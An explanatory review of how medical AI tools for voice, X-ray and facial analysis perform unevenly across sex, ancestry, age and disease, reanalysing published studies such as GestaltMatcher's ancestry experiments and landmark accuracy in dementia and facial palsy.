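For anxiety, the researchers used 229 recordings of 30 native English speakers giving talks. A simple linear model estimated each speaker's self-reported anxiety from pitch, loudness and small irregularities in both. The researchers tested the model only on speakers whose recordings had not been used to train it.

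| Speakers | People | Average anxiety reported | Average anxiety estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| African American men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |

On average, the model overestimated African American speakers' anxiety by seven or eight points and underestimated Hispanic speakers' anxiety by three to five. Its average estimate for each group was close to 50.4, the average for all the recordings. A model that extracts little useful information from a voice makes the smallest errors by estimating near the overall average. The estimates for white speakers were nearly right because their reported anxiety happened to be close to that average, not because the model was better at detecting anxiety in their voices.

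Having the same number of recordings from each of the six groups would hardly have helped, because the overall average would still have been about 49.8 and the model would still have needed better evidence of anxiety.

The sample is too small to establish differences between the groups themselves. Yang and colleagues treated the 229 recordings as independent in their statistical tests, although some groups had only two or three people. The study also cannot show whether a group was more anxious or just gave higher answers on the questionnaire.

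### Missed depression in women and men

Yang and colleagues studied depression using interviews with 44 women and 63 men from DAIC-WOZ, a widely used research collection. They counted anyone who scored above 9 on a standard questionnaire as depressed. Seventeen women (39%) and 14 men (22%) did, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

With all 88 acoustic features, the model flagged one woman and one man as depressed, so it missed at least 16 of the 17 depressed women and at least 13 of the 14 depressed men. It severely underestimated depression in women and did nearly as badly for men, and its performance was close to chance for both.

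CU Boulder's press release, *AI for mental health screening may carry biases based on gender, race* (2024), said the tools seemed to underdiagnose women more than men, and noted that they flagged equal numbers of each although the women had much higher rates of depression symptoms. The numbers flagged were equal, but they were only one woman and one man. When the researchers transformed the features to reduce information about gender, 10 of 13 versions flagged significantly too many men. Some versions flagged too many women and others too few, but none of those differences were significant.

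Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite problem in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*. They argue that depression models tend to overdiagnose women because they learn that women are depressed more often. In their DAIC-WOZ training data, 38% of women and 24% of men were depressed. In the test data, the rates were 29% and 30%, so a model that had learned to treat a woman's voice as a sign of depression would make more mistakes.

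### Phones, noise and familiar voices

Recording conditions strongly affect voice models. *A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease* applied the same method to controlled recordings and to mPower's home recordings, and the results were clearly worse for the home ones. If one group records itself in noisier rooms or on worse phones, its results will probably be worse.

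Parkinson's drugs can also change the voice, so *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks identify Parkinson's disease from spectrogram images* excluded mPower recordings that patients had made just after taking them. The researchers also listened for excessive noise and excluded people with other conditions that affect the voice.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* explains that a model can do well by recognising people it has heard before when the same person's recordings appear in both training and test data. If the women in such a dataset had made more recordings each than the men, this alone could make the model look more accurate for women.

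Scanners, like microphones, can give a model a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* cites evidence that the scanner model can strongly predict which X-rays are labelled as hip fractures.

### Encoding a group and misusing it

Probes can often recover a patient's age, sex or race from an embedding. This does not show that a clinical model uses the information, or that it uses it wrongly. A voice embedding may reveal sex simply because men's and women's voices differ in pitch.

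Information about a patient's group can be medically useful. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) note in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A voice model may likewise need information about a speaker's sex to detect an unusually low pitch. In the depression study by Yang and colleagues, the five features that best indicated depression were all among the 20 that best separated women from men, so removing information about sex could also remove signs of illness.

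The same information does harm when its link to the disease is spurious, or when a model uses it in place of signs of disease. *Parkinson's disease assessment with selfie video via feature engineering and explainable AI* describes a face model developed with 20 patients, 11 of them men, and 20 healthy people, 5 of them men. A model that labelled every man as having Parkinson's and every woman as healthy would be right for 26 of the 40 people, or 65%, without using any symptoms, but it would miss all nine women with the disease.

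Brown and colleagues tested whether models misuse age by varying how much information about age the models contained. They trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, gave them a second task of predicting the patient's age, and rewarded or penalised success at that task to different degrees. If the models with more information about age are also less fair, that suggests they use age as a shortcut.

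This pattern was weak in the original data. It became much stronger when the researchers removed some X-rays so that patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages. How much information a model held about age did not reliably indicate how fair it was. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on the skewed data.

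Unequal performance can also arise without such a shortcut. Brown and colleagues found that a skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but that changing how much it encoded about age had no statistically significant effect on fairness. They did not identify the cause. Acne may look different on older skin, or the training data may have included too few older people with acne.

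*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) addresses the problem that a disease and ageing can change an image in similar ways. Glaucoma, for instance, affects the same part of the eye as ageing does. If a model gets worse after researchers remove information about age, it may have been using age as a shortcut, or the removal may have deleted real signs of glaucoma.

To tell these apart, Sharma pairs each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex then no longer predict who is ill, so a shortcut based on them stops working, but real signs of disease remain useful. Removing any information from an embedding can lower accuracy a little, so the test also includes a comparison in which ages and sexes are shuffled among the patients:

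excess change = change in AUC after removing real age and sex − average change after removing shuffled age and sex

An excess change near zero points to a shortcut, and a clearly negative one points to real signs of disease that overlap with age or sex.

Sharma tested six encoders on eye photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of encoder and disease. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12. After matching, none of the excess losses exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect. Shortcuts therefore best explain most of the losses, although the test could have missed smaller overlaps. One of the glaucoma datasets had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match by sex as well as age.

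These results suggest that the problem comes from the clinical data, since how much a model relied on age depended on how closely age and disease were correlated among its patients. A simpler check is whether healthy older people get higher disease scores than healthy younger ones. In the small glaucoma dataset, where patients were older than healthy people, the correlation between disease score and age among healthy eyes was 0.26 with a frozen encoder and 0.47 to 0.50 after partial fine-tuning. The AUC barely changed, so a team that checked only the AUC would have missed this increase.

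## Diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs

Rare genetic disorders offer the best clinical test of these explanations in face models, because the developers of the main diagnostic tools have published which internet photographs they used for pretraining. They have also changed the mix of patient ancestries in the clinical data and measured how this affected accuracy.

### From scoring syndromes to matching faces

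*DeepGestalt* (Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues, 2018) describes the system of the same name, which Face2Gene uses to give doctors a list of possible syndromes for a patient's photograph. The software marks 130 points on the face, straightens it, and makes several crops, including the whole face and regions such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Each crop goes to its own neural network. The developers pretrained these networks to recognise the people in CASIA-WebFace, the mostly Caucasian celebrity collection, then fine-tuned them to tell syndromes apart using patients' photographs from Face2Gene.

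For a new patient, each of DeepGestalt's networks scores every syndrome, and the system ranks the syndromes by average score. The correct syndrome was among the top ten for 91% of 502 test photographs, which covered 92 syndromes. But DeepGestalt can only suggest syndromes from its training data, which included 216 at the time.

GestaltMatcher, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2022, removes this limit. It discards the network's last layer, which scores the syndromes, and uses the 320 numbers from the layer before it as an embedding. It then ranks disorders by their nearest match in a gallery of diagnosed patients. One photograph of a diagnosed patient is enough to add a disorder to the gallery. Its encoder, too, was pretrained on CASIA-WebFace.

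In 2023, Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues introduced a version called GestaltMatcher-Arc in *Improving Deep Facial Phenotyping for Ultra-rare Disorder Verification Using Model Ensembles*. It uses deeper networks, the ArcFace training method and a much larger pretraining collection, Glint360K, with 17 million photographs of 360,000 people. The system combines three encoders, two fine-tuned on patients and one trained only on face recognition. Each encoder processes the original photograph, its mirror image and grayscale copies of both, producing twelve embeddings in total. The system then averages the twelve distances to each face in the gallery.

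| Version | Pretraining faces | Training on patients | How it ranks disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGestalt | CASIA-WebFace | Networks for each part of the face fine-tuned | By score, for syndromes in its training data |
| GestaltMatcher | CASIA-WebFace | Encoder fine-tuned | By nearest face in the gallery |
| GestaltMatcher-Arc | Glint360K | Last layers of two encoders fine-tuned, third encoder unchanged | By nearest face in the gallery |

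The move to Glint360K made the pretraining data 34 times larger, but not necessarily more diverse, since the racial make-up of Glint360K is unknown.

### Five collections of internet faces

Before choosing Glint360K, Hustinx and colleagues compared encoders of the same design pretrained on five collections. They fine-tuned each one on 5,100 photographs of patients with 204 disorders, then tested it on new photographs of people with those disorders. They also tested it on 245 rarer disorders left out of the fine-tuning, with two to six patients each. The table gives top-1 accuracy, averaged over disorders.

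| Pretraining collection | People | Disorders in the fine-tuning data | Rarer disorders, before fine-tuning | Rarer disorders, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 27.5% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 35.4% | 22.7% | 19.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned | 85,000 | 40.0% | 29.0% | 21.9% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, another cleaned version | 93,000 | 45.1% | 29.5% | 24.3% |
| Glint360K | 360,000 | 41.6% | 33.0% | 26.6% |

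Encoders pretrained on more people generally did better, even after fine-tuning. The difference likely persisted partly because the researchers fine-tuned only the classifier and the layer below it, which produces the embedding, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

Fine-tuning also made every encoder worse at the rarer disorders. Hustinx and colleagues think the encoders overfitted to the disorders in the fine-tuning data and lost some of what they had learned about faces in general, which is why GestaltMatcher-Arc includes an encoder that was never trained on photographs of patients. The diagnosis of a child with an extremely rare disorder therefore depends heavily on what the encoders learned from internet photographs.

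This is good evidence that the choice of pretraining faces affects diagnosis. It doesn't show that the choice affects some groups more than others, because the study reports no results by ancestry and the collections differ in size as well as composition. Hustinx and colleagues call for methods that take imbalances in ethnicity, sex and age into account.

### Early reports of an ancestry gap

Ancestry also makes facial diagnosis harder for clinicians. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx et al., 2024) notes that upward-slanting eyes are common in healthy Asian people but can suggest a syndrome in other people. It also cites a 2017 study by Lumaka and colleagues, in which European clinicians failed to recognise unusual facial features in people of African ancestry.

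The study by Lumaka and colleagues is also the best-known early evidence that the software performs differently across ancestries. According to Hustinx and colleagues, it found that DeepGestalt's performance was biased by the imbalance of ethnic groups in its training data. Lesmann and colleagues are more hopeful, and think the study's results for African patients with Down syndrome suggest that one model can serve several ancestries if its training data are diverse enough. Down syndrome is an easy case, though, because it is common enough for doctors to find more patients, which they can't do for many other disorders.

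Later studies found smaller gaps. Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, tested a newer version of DeepGestalt on 323 patients with 17 syndromes. It ranked the right syndrome among its first ten suggestions for 90% of white patients and 97% of the others. The second group had only about 50 patients, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%.

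Pantel and colleagues found a gap between white people and others when they used DeepGestalt to separate patients from healthy people. DeepGestalt cannot label a face as unremarkable, and it listed fragile X syndrome among its top 30 suggestions for 82% of the healthy people. Using only its highest score, the researchers got an AUC of 0.71 for both white people and others. Training a simple classifier on all 30 scores raised the AUC to 0.88 for white people but only to 0.79 for others.

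They attribute this difference to having few photographs of people who were not white. That is plausible, because they seem to have trained a separate classifier for each group, one on more than 500 photographs and the other on about 100. If so, the gap arose in the last step of training, which used scores that had worked equally well for both groups.

Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 4,796 photographs, in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*. D-Score rates how strongly a face suggests any syndrome. The researchers concluded that ethnicity had not been shown to influence any of the three tools.

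This is weak reassurance, because ethnicity was unknown for half of the photographs and Reiter and colleagues put everyone who was not white into a single group. They also compared the size of the tools' scores across ethnic groups, not how often each group got the right diagnosis. In the largest set of patients, white patients' scores differed significantly from those of other patients. Reiter and colleagues call for more diverse test data.

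### A gap hidden by the mix of disorders

Lesmann and colleagues set out to measure the effect of ancestry directly. They built the GestaltMatcher Database from published case reports and photographs contributed by doctors and patients around the world. The version they analyzed has 10,980 photographs of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. Among patients whose ancestry is known, 67% are European, 19% Asian and 7% African. More than 40% of the photographs of African patients had never been published, so a team relying on medical journals would have missed them.

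In a test on 882 photographs covering 275 disorders, GestaltMatcher-Arc's top-1 accuracy was 62.07% for African patients, 55.45% for Europeans and 53.54% for Asians. Accuracy was nearly equal for men and women. Among age groups, it was lowest for babies under one, at 53%.

When Lesmann and colleagues looked only at the six disorders that appeared in both groups, the tool did better for European patients than for African patients by 16.96 percentage points. The overall figures seem to favour African patients, but the two groups had different mixes of disorders, and some disorders are much easier to recognise than others. The published percentages can be converted back into numbers of photographs.

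| | African patients | European patients |
|---|---|---|
| Six shared disorders | 9 of 14 correct (64%) | 26 of 32 correct (81%) |
| All other disorders | 9 of 15 correct (60%) | 264 of 491 correct (54%) |
| Total | 18 of 29 correct (62%) | 290 of 523 correct (55%) |

The six shared disorders were fairly easy to diagnose. They accounted for almost half of the African photographs but only 6% of the European ones. Most of the European photographs showed a wide range of other disorders, including extremely rare ones. If the six disorders had made up the same share of the European photographs as of the African ones, European accuracy would have been about 67%, five percentage points above African accuracy instead of seven below it.

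The reversal shows why a comparison of groups has to account for their disorders, but 14 photographs are far too few to measure the gap. If the tool had got two more of them right, the difference would have been less than three points. The comparison with Asian patients uses more data, with 36 shared disorders, 83 Asian photographs and 139 European ones. The tool scored 6.92 points higher on the European photographs, a difference that could still be due to chance.

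On 20 shared disorders, the tool did better for patients in a mixed group called "Others" than for Europeans, by 81% to 70%. Lesmann and colleagues suggest that the Latin Americans in this group have facial features similar to those of Europeans. That could explain similar results for the two groups, but not better results for the mixed group. The mix of cases could still explain the difference, because two groups with the same disorders can have different numbers of patients with each.

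### Replacing European patients in the training data

To test whether more diverse patient data would help, Lesmann and colleagues started with about 3,140 photographs of European patients. They created two training sets by adding about 1,570 photographs of either other Europeans or patients with other ancestries, then fine-tuned a model on each set. The sets matched in size and distribution of disorders. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with different random samples, testing both models on the same photographs each time.

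Top-1 accuracy, averaged over 13 ancestry groups, was 49.65% with the extra Europeans and 66.90% with the extra non-Europeans. The table shows the eight groups with the most test photographs.

| Ancestry | Test photographs, on average | Extra Europeans | Extra non-Europeans | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 445 | 56.2% | 52.4% | −3.8 |
| East Asian | 31 | 37.8% | 55.8% | +18.0 |
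| Middle Eastern and West Asian | 30 | 36.1% | 46.8% | +10.7 |
| Latin American and Hispanic | 28 | 66.2% | 68.9% | +2.7 |
| South Asian | 19 | 53.7% | 72.2% | +18.5 |
| Sub-Saharan African | 18 | 28.9% | 54.2% | +25.3 |
| Other Asian | 16 | 41.6% | 64.7% | +23.0 |
| Native American | 15 | 83.9% | 84.6% | +0.6 |

Accuracy for sub-Saharan Africans nearly doubled, even though the more diverse training set had only about 119 photographs of them. Accuracy improved little for Latin Americans and Native Americans, for whom the European model already worked well.

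The average over groups gives four photographs of African Americans the same weight as 445 of Europeans, so a few tiny groups could distort it. When all the non-European photographs are pooled to check for this, accuracy on them rises from roughly 48% to 64%, nearly as large a gain as in the published average. Across all patients, including Europeans, accuracy rises only from about 54% to 56%.

The paper gives the average top-5 accuracy of the European model as 69.95%, but the figures for the 13 groups average 67.95%, so the gain in top-5 accuracy was 13.3 points rather than the reported 11.3. The abstract also states that accuracy did not fall for Europeans, but their top-1 accuracy fell by 3.82 points. That loss is partly due to the study's design, which kept the total number of photographs fixed, whereas a hospital could add non-European patients without removing any Europeans.

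After training on the more diverse set, the model was more accurate for non-Europeans than for Europeans. The groups still had different disorders, so this doesn't mean that the gap reversed. The change within each group is more informative, because both models were tested on the same photographs.

Part of that change could come from a shortcut, because some disorders in the database are more common among patients of one ancestry than another. If most of the database's South-East Asian patients have one of a few disorders, a model can improve its guesses just by recognising that a face is South-East Asian. Training on more such patients would strengthen this association. The shortcut would help on test photographs from the same database but could fail at a hospital in Jakarta whose patients have other disorders.

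Even so, this is the best evidence from patients that clinical data can close much of an ancestry gap. Both models had the same pretraining, and the fine-tuning method changes only the last part of the network, so the earlier layers must have captured much of what was needed to diagnose African and Asian patients, even though the model trained only on Europeans made poor use of it.

But Lesmann and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining. An encoder pretrained on more diverse faces might have started with a smaller gap, or needed fewer patients to close it. The 2023 comparison of five face collections varied the pretraining but didn't separate patients by ancestry. Nobody seems to have combined the two experiments, so we don't know how much of the gap is inherited from pretraining.

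### Adding patients to the gallery

Adding a group's patients to GestaltMatcher's gallery can also improve results for that group, without retraining the encoder. Suppose a Nigerian child has Williams syndrome, and the gallery has only European patients. The nearest patient with Williams syndrome is at a distance of 0.80 from the child, but a patient with a different disorder is at 0.76, so the system ranks the wrong disorder first. If a doctor adds a Nigerian patient with Williams syndrome at a distance of 0.70, the system ranks Williams syndrome first.

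Lesmann and colleagues started with a gallery of 4,911 photographs of Europeans and added the other 3,883 photographs in steps of 10%, repeating this ten times with different random samples. Top-1 accuracy for non-European groups clearly rose as the gallery grew. Accuracy for Europeans did not change, even after all the photographs had been added, presumably because most Europeans' nearest matches were still other Europeans.

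The test probably overestimates the benefit of adding patients to the gallery. The full gallery had 8,794 photographs, the same number as the training and validation sets combined, so the encoder had apparently already learned from most of the patients whom the researchers added. Adding patients who are new to the encoder might help less. A hospital could check this by adding some of its own patients and testing the system on others.

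A larger gallery could also produce wrong matches. If its only Nigerian patient has a different disorder, the child with Williams syndrome might match that patient because of their shared ancestry. The gallery therefore needs patients of each ancestry with many different disorders, which is hard when a disorder has only a handful of known patients.

### The tools in 2026

The database has continued to grow, with a new version released in May 2026. The 2026 study by Hustinx and colleagues kept the three-encoder design, including the Glint360K encoder that has never trained on patients, and changed how the system uses the gallery. It averages the embeddings of all the photographs of a patient. It also compares the patient with the average embedding of each disorder, called a centroid, as well as with the nearest individual:

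distance to a disorder = 0.75 × distance to its centroid + 0.25 × distance to its nearest patient

These changes raised top-1 accuracy from 38.5% to 48.8% for disorders in the training data and from 19.4% to 23.8% for rarer ones. The study doesn't report accuracy by ancestry, but it mentions ancestry as a limitation and notes that better use of the gallery may not help groups whose disorders the encoder separates poorly.

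The new formula could undo some of the benefit of a diverse gallery. In the example of the Nigerian child, suppose most gallery patients with Williams syndrome are European, and their centroid is 0.85 from the child. With the nearest Williams patient at 0.70, the combined distance is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.81. If the wrong disorder has a centroid at 0.80 and its nearest patient at 0.76, its combined distance is 0.79, and it ranks first again. The centroids may instead help patients of every ancestry by reducing the influence of chance matches. Results by ancestry would settle the question, and the database already records the ancestry of most patients.

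SyndroDX's *GestaltMatcher-Arc (GMDB)*, an independent reconstruction of the encoder, also starts from Glint360K. Geneticists use GestaltMatcher for research as well as diagnosis. In *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2*, researchers used it to compare the faces of 11 patients with a newly described syndrome with one another, with those of 90 patients with a related syndrome, and with those of 100 people with other disorders. They left out comparisons between siblings, who look alike for reasons unrelated to the syndrome. Shared ancestry can also make patients look alike.

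Ancestry can also distort the results of tools that don't use a face recognition encoder. *FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes 120 measurements of a face and reports how many standard deviations each is from the average. The averages come from 886 photographs of people from three ancestry groups, pooled into one set.

Suppose a measurement averages 10 in one group and 12 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the groups are the same size, the pooled average is 11 and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.4. A value of 12 from either group is 0.7 standard deviations above the pooled average, although it is average for the second group and two standard deviations above average for the first. FaceKit lets users supply their own reference photographs, so a clinic with enough photographs of healthy people could compare each patient with healthy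 people of the same ancestry.

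## Reading faces changed by age, dementia or paralysis

Internet collections contain few people of any ancestry who are very old, have dementia or can't move part of their face, so software that scores pain, facial weakness or Parkinson's disease is pretrained on few examples of the patients it will assess. This can cause a difference in accuracy between groups of healthy people, such as the young and the old (a demographic gap), or between patients and otherwise similar healthy people (a disease gap). Few studies compare enough groups to measure both gaps.

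### From a face to a pain score

In most of these tools, a detector finds the face, and a second model places landmarks on it, usually 68 points along the jaw, brows, eyes, nose and mouth. Software then uses the landmarks and the appearance of the skin to estimate which parts of the face have moved. A formula or a clinical model turns the movements into a score.

Pain researchers describe the movements using the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into small units such as lowering the brows. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, put the time a trained person needs to code one minute of video at about 100 minutes, which is why they want to automate it. A common pain score has four parts:

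pain score = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening) + (nose wrinkling or lip raising) + eye closure

Only the stronger movement in each bracket counts. The first three parts each range from 0 to 5 and eye closure is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16.

Suppose an 85-year-old woman is resting without pain. The software mistakes the deep lines between her brows for brow lowering of strength 2. It also places the landmarks on her upper eyelids slightly too low, so it detects eyelid tightening of strength 1. These add up to a score of 3, which one system that Prkachin and Hammal describe would class as strong pain. If the landmarks instead fail to follow a real grimace, the score stays low, and a patient who can't speak may go without pain relief.

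Sometimes the software fails to find facial landmarks at all. Aldridge, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Human vs. Machine Learning Based Detection of Facial Weakness Using Video Analysis*, dropped 13 of 202 web videos because of such failures, which they attributed to lighting and head position. Their model classified 89% of the rest correctly. Counting the 13 dropped videos as errors would lower its accuracy to 83%. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* warns that discarding poor frames changes the evidence behind a patient's result, which matters most if sicker patients have more frames discarded.

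Aldridge and colleagues classified faces by patterns of light and dark edges because they considered landmark positions too error-prone. They still needed landmarks to align the faces. Their videos showed 155 people with light skin and 34 with dark skin. They published accuracy for everyone together, so readers can't tell whether it differed by skin colour.

### Older adults with and without dementia

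*Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) compared pretrained tools on videos of 86 older adults, 44 who were cognitively healthy and 42 who had dementia and lived in long-term care. The videos showed each person lying still and then being moved by a physiotherapist to find painful areas. Human experts marked the correct facial landmarks and coded the facial movements.

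The tools placed landmarks significantly more accurately on the healthy adults' faces, and retraining on faces from both groups improved accuracy. Their accuracy in detecting facial movements did not differ between the groups. Prkachin, who worked on the study, and Hammal suggest that the tools may have detected movements poorly in everyone.

*Classification of elderly pain severity* (Gomutbutra, Kittisares and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from this study for OpenFace, a free tool that measures facial landmarks and movements. OpenFace was right 54% of the time when it detected brow lowering and 70% of the time when it detected eye closure. In another study, of people under 30, the figures were 98% for brow lowering and 73% for blinking. The comparison is rough because these percentages also depend on how often people make each movement, but the difference for brow lowering suggests that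 age may cause errors even without dementia.

In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) then tested seven landmark methods on eight frontal images of each of the same 86 people. Three collections that developers commonly use to train such methods came from Flickr and web searches, with keywords such as "family" and "boy" for one of them. Most of the faces were of children and young people who looked happy or neutral.

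The table shows the percentage of images in which the average landmark error was within 5% of the face's diagonal. The researchers retrained four of the methods on images of these older adults, always leaving out the person they were testing.

| Method | Healthy, before retraining | Dementia, before retraining | Healthy, after retraining | Dementia, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
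| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| FAN-2D | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| FAN-3D | 71.9% | 50.6% | not retrained | not retrained |
| MDM | 91.8% | 70.2% | not retrained | not retrained |
| PRNet | 76.1% | 64.3% | not retrained | not retrained |

Before retraining, every method did worse for people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points. The statistical tests treat the eight images of each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but chance seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

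Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining improves results for both healthy adults and people with dementia but can't reduce the gap between them. That is too pessimistic for FAN-2D. It failed on 18% of images of healthy adults and 38% of images of people with dementia before retraining, and on 4% and 10% afterwards, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 6. Their conclusion is more reasonable in relative terms, because FAN-2D was still more than twice as likely to fail on an image of someone with dementia.

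The whole-face figures also don't show that FAN-2D got worse on the eyes. Its success rate there fell from 99% to 95% for healthy adults and from 96% to 88% for people with dementia. On the jaw, it rose from 20% in both groups to 71% for healthy adults and 64% for people with dementia. The pain formula uses the eyes and ignores the jaw line, so a hospital could install the model with the better whole-face figures and get less accurate pain scores. Some of the improvement on the jaw may come from the model learning how these annotators mark it. In later work on facial paralysis, models fine-tuned on one annotator's landmarks matched other annotators' landmarks less well.

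The tolerance is also loose. On a face measuring 18 centimetres from corner to corner, 5% is 9 millimetres, about the height of an open eye, so a model could meet this standard without being able to tell whether the eye is closing.

Pretraining can't explain the whole gap. When the researchers trained AAM, an older statistical method, on web photographs, the gap was 16 points. It fell to 10 points when they retrained AAM only on these older adults, about half of whom had dementia, so the training faces may account for some of the gap.

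Everyone in the comparison was old, so the gap isn't between young and old people. It could come from the disease's effect on the face or from something associated with the disease. For example, Prkachin and Hammal cite evidence that people with dementia react to pain with stronger facial expressions, and strong expressions may be harder to track. The published results don't report men and women separately or compare racial groups.

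### Facial palsy, stroke and ALS

Facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, often affects only one side of the face. Doctors can measure its severity by comparing the two sides. Suppose the left corner of a patient's mouth hangs 8 millimetres lower than the right. If a model trained almost entirely on symmetrical faces places the left corner 4 millimetres too high, the measured difference is 4 millimetres, half the real one.

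In *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy*, Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues (2019) tested a popular method for locating facial landmarks that others had trained on 11,500 photographs of healthy people. They then retrained it on 1,440 photographs of 180 patients. Three clinicians marked the correct landmarks. The test set had ten other patients and ten healthy people, each making eight expressions. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the distance between the eyes.

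| Training photographs | Error for healthy people | Error for patients |
|---|---|---|
| 11,500 of healthy people | 7.09% | 8.56% |
| 1,440 of patients | 6.87% | 6.03% |

Retraining removed the patients' disadvantage without making the model worse for healthy people. Guarin and colleagues think their standardised photographs helped, since every patient faced the camera in good light. But accuracy hardly improved on photographs of healthy people taken at the same clinic with the same expressions, so most of the gain must have come from learning what palsy looks like. This is good evidence that training on the right faces can close an accuracy gap caused by disease.

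The test set of ten patients was too small to show whether the model performs differently across demographic groups. Of the 200 patients in the database, 160 were white, 11 were Black and 5 were children, so the test set probably included at most one Black patient. The researchers warn that the model may work best for middle-aged white women, the largest group in the training data.

Fine-tuning may need even fewer patients. In a later experiment, fine-tuning a neural network on eight photographs of one palsy patient improved landmark accuracy for other patients, and the benefit levelled off at 320 photographs of 40 patients. Recruiting 40 patients is much easier than recruiting the thousands of people in a web collection, but those 40 might all come from one ethnic group.

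Emotion recognition improves with training on patients too. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues used photographs of 45 patients expressing six emotions. Accuracy was 24% before training on palsy faces, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. Training raised it to 67%, with 72% for mild paralysis, 66% for moderate and 62% for severe. The decline with severity is consistent with paralysis itself making expressions harder to recognise.

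*A New Dataset for Facial Motion Analysis in Individuals With Neurological Disorders* (Bandini, 2021) used videos of people with stroke or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and found bias in pretrained landmark models. The dataset has more than 3,300 frames with hand-marked landmarks, but *A systemic review of facial expression recognition (FER) in stroke* (May 2026) counts only 36 people in it: 14 with stroke, 11 with ALS and 11 healthy. The review calls it the only public resource that combines such patients' videos with landmarks and clinical data. Splitting the 14 stroke patients by sex, age and race would leave groups of one or two.

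### Recognising pain

A gap in landmark accuracy between groups doesn't necessarily produce a gap in pain scores. Prkachin and Hammal report that Rezaei and colleagues trained a pain detector on people with shoulder injuries and on older adults with and without dementia. Its AUC was 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for the others. The detector compares each frame with a reference frame, which should cancel out permanent wrinkles if both show the same person. But the pain labels came from human coding of facial expressions, so the result doesn't show that the detector is equally good at finding the pain that patients in each group feel.

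About 41% of studies on automated pain recognition use a dataset of only 25 shoulder patients. In related work on facial movements, accuracy kept improving until the training data included about 60 people. In 2021, Prkachin and Hammal wrote that nobody had yet studied how automatic pain detection varies between men and women or between racial groups.

Similar software is already less accurate for healthy older adults. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* cites a test of four emotion recognition systems, all of which were least accurate for older adults. Jiang, Yan and Mayrand (2024), in *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly*, report that commercial tools work fairly well for white adults but can lose much of their accuracy with other ethnic and age groups. For patients with dementia, the disease itself may reduce accuracy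 further.

Gomutbutra and colleagues tried OpenFace on 255 older Thai patients with chronic pain. They say it was trained mainly on data from young, healthy white people. Their best model sorted pain into mild, moderate and severe with 58% accuracy, but its AUCs for the three levels were between 0.41 and 0.51, no better than chance. The correlation between the standard pain score and the patients' own ratings was only 0.12.

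Chronic pain may show less on the face than the sudden pain of moving an injured shoulder, and Gomutbutra and colleagues also suggest that Thai patients may be more reserved about showing pain. Either could explain the results, rather than the training faces. Results were similar across age groups, but the study had no young or white patients for comparison, so it can't identify a demographic gap. It also didn't include people without pain.

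*SynPain* (2025) uses computer-generated faces with and without expressions of pain. It found that existing pain detectors performed substantially better on some demographic groups than on others, a difference that smaller, less diverse datasets could not reveal. Adding synthetic faces of a matching age to the training data raised average precision on real clinical data by a relative 7%, which would take a detector from 0.50 to 0.535, for example.

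Researchers can use synthetic faces to test models on groups that are rare in clinical datasets. But image generators also learn largely from internet photographs, so a generated face of an 85-year-old in pain may be unrealistic. The improvement on real patients is more convincing evidence than the gaps measured on synthetic faces.

### Parkinson's disease from a selfie

Parkinson's often makes the face less expressive, so a tracker that underestimates movement in old faces could make healthy older people appear to have the disease. *Estimation of Orofacial Kinematics in Parkinson's Disease* (2020) lists this kind of error among its limitations, because its pretrained landmark models were known to be less accurate for elderly people and neurological patients.

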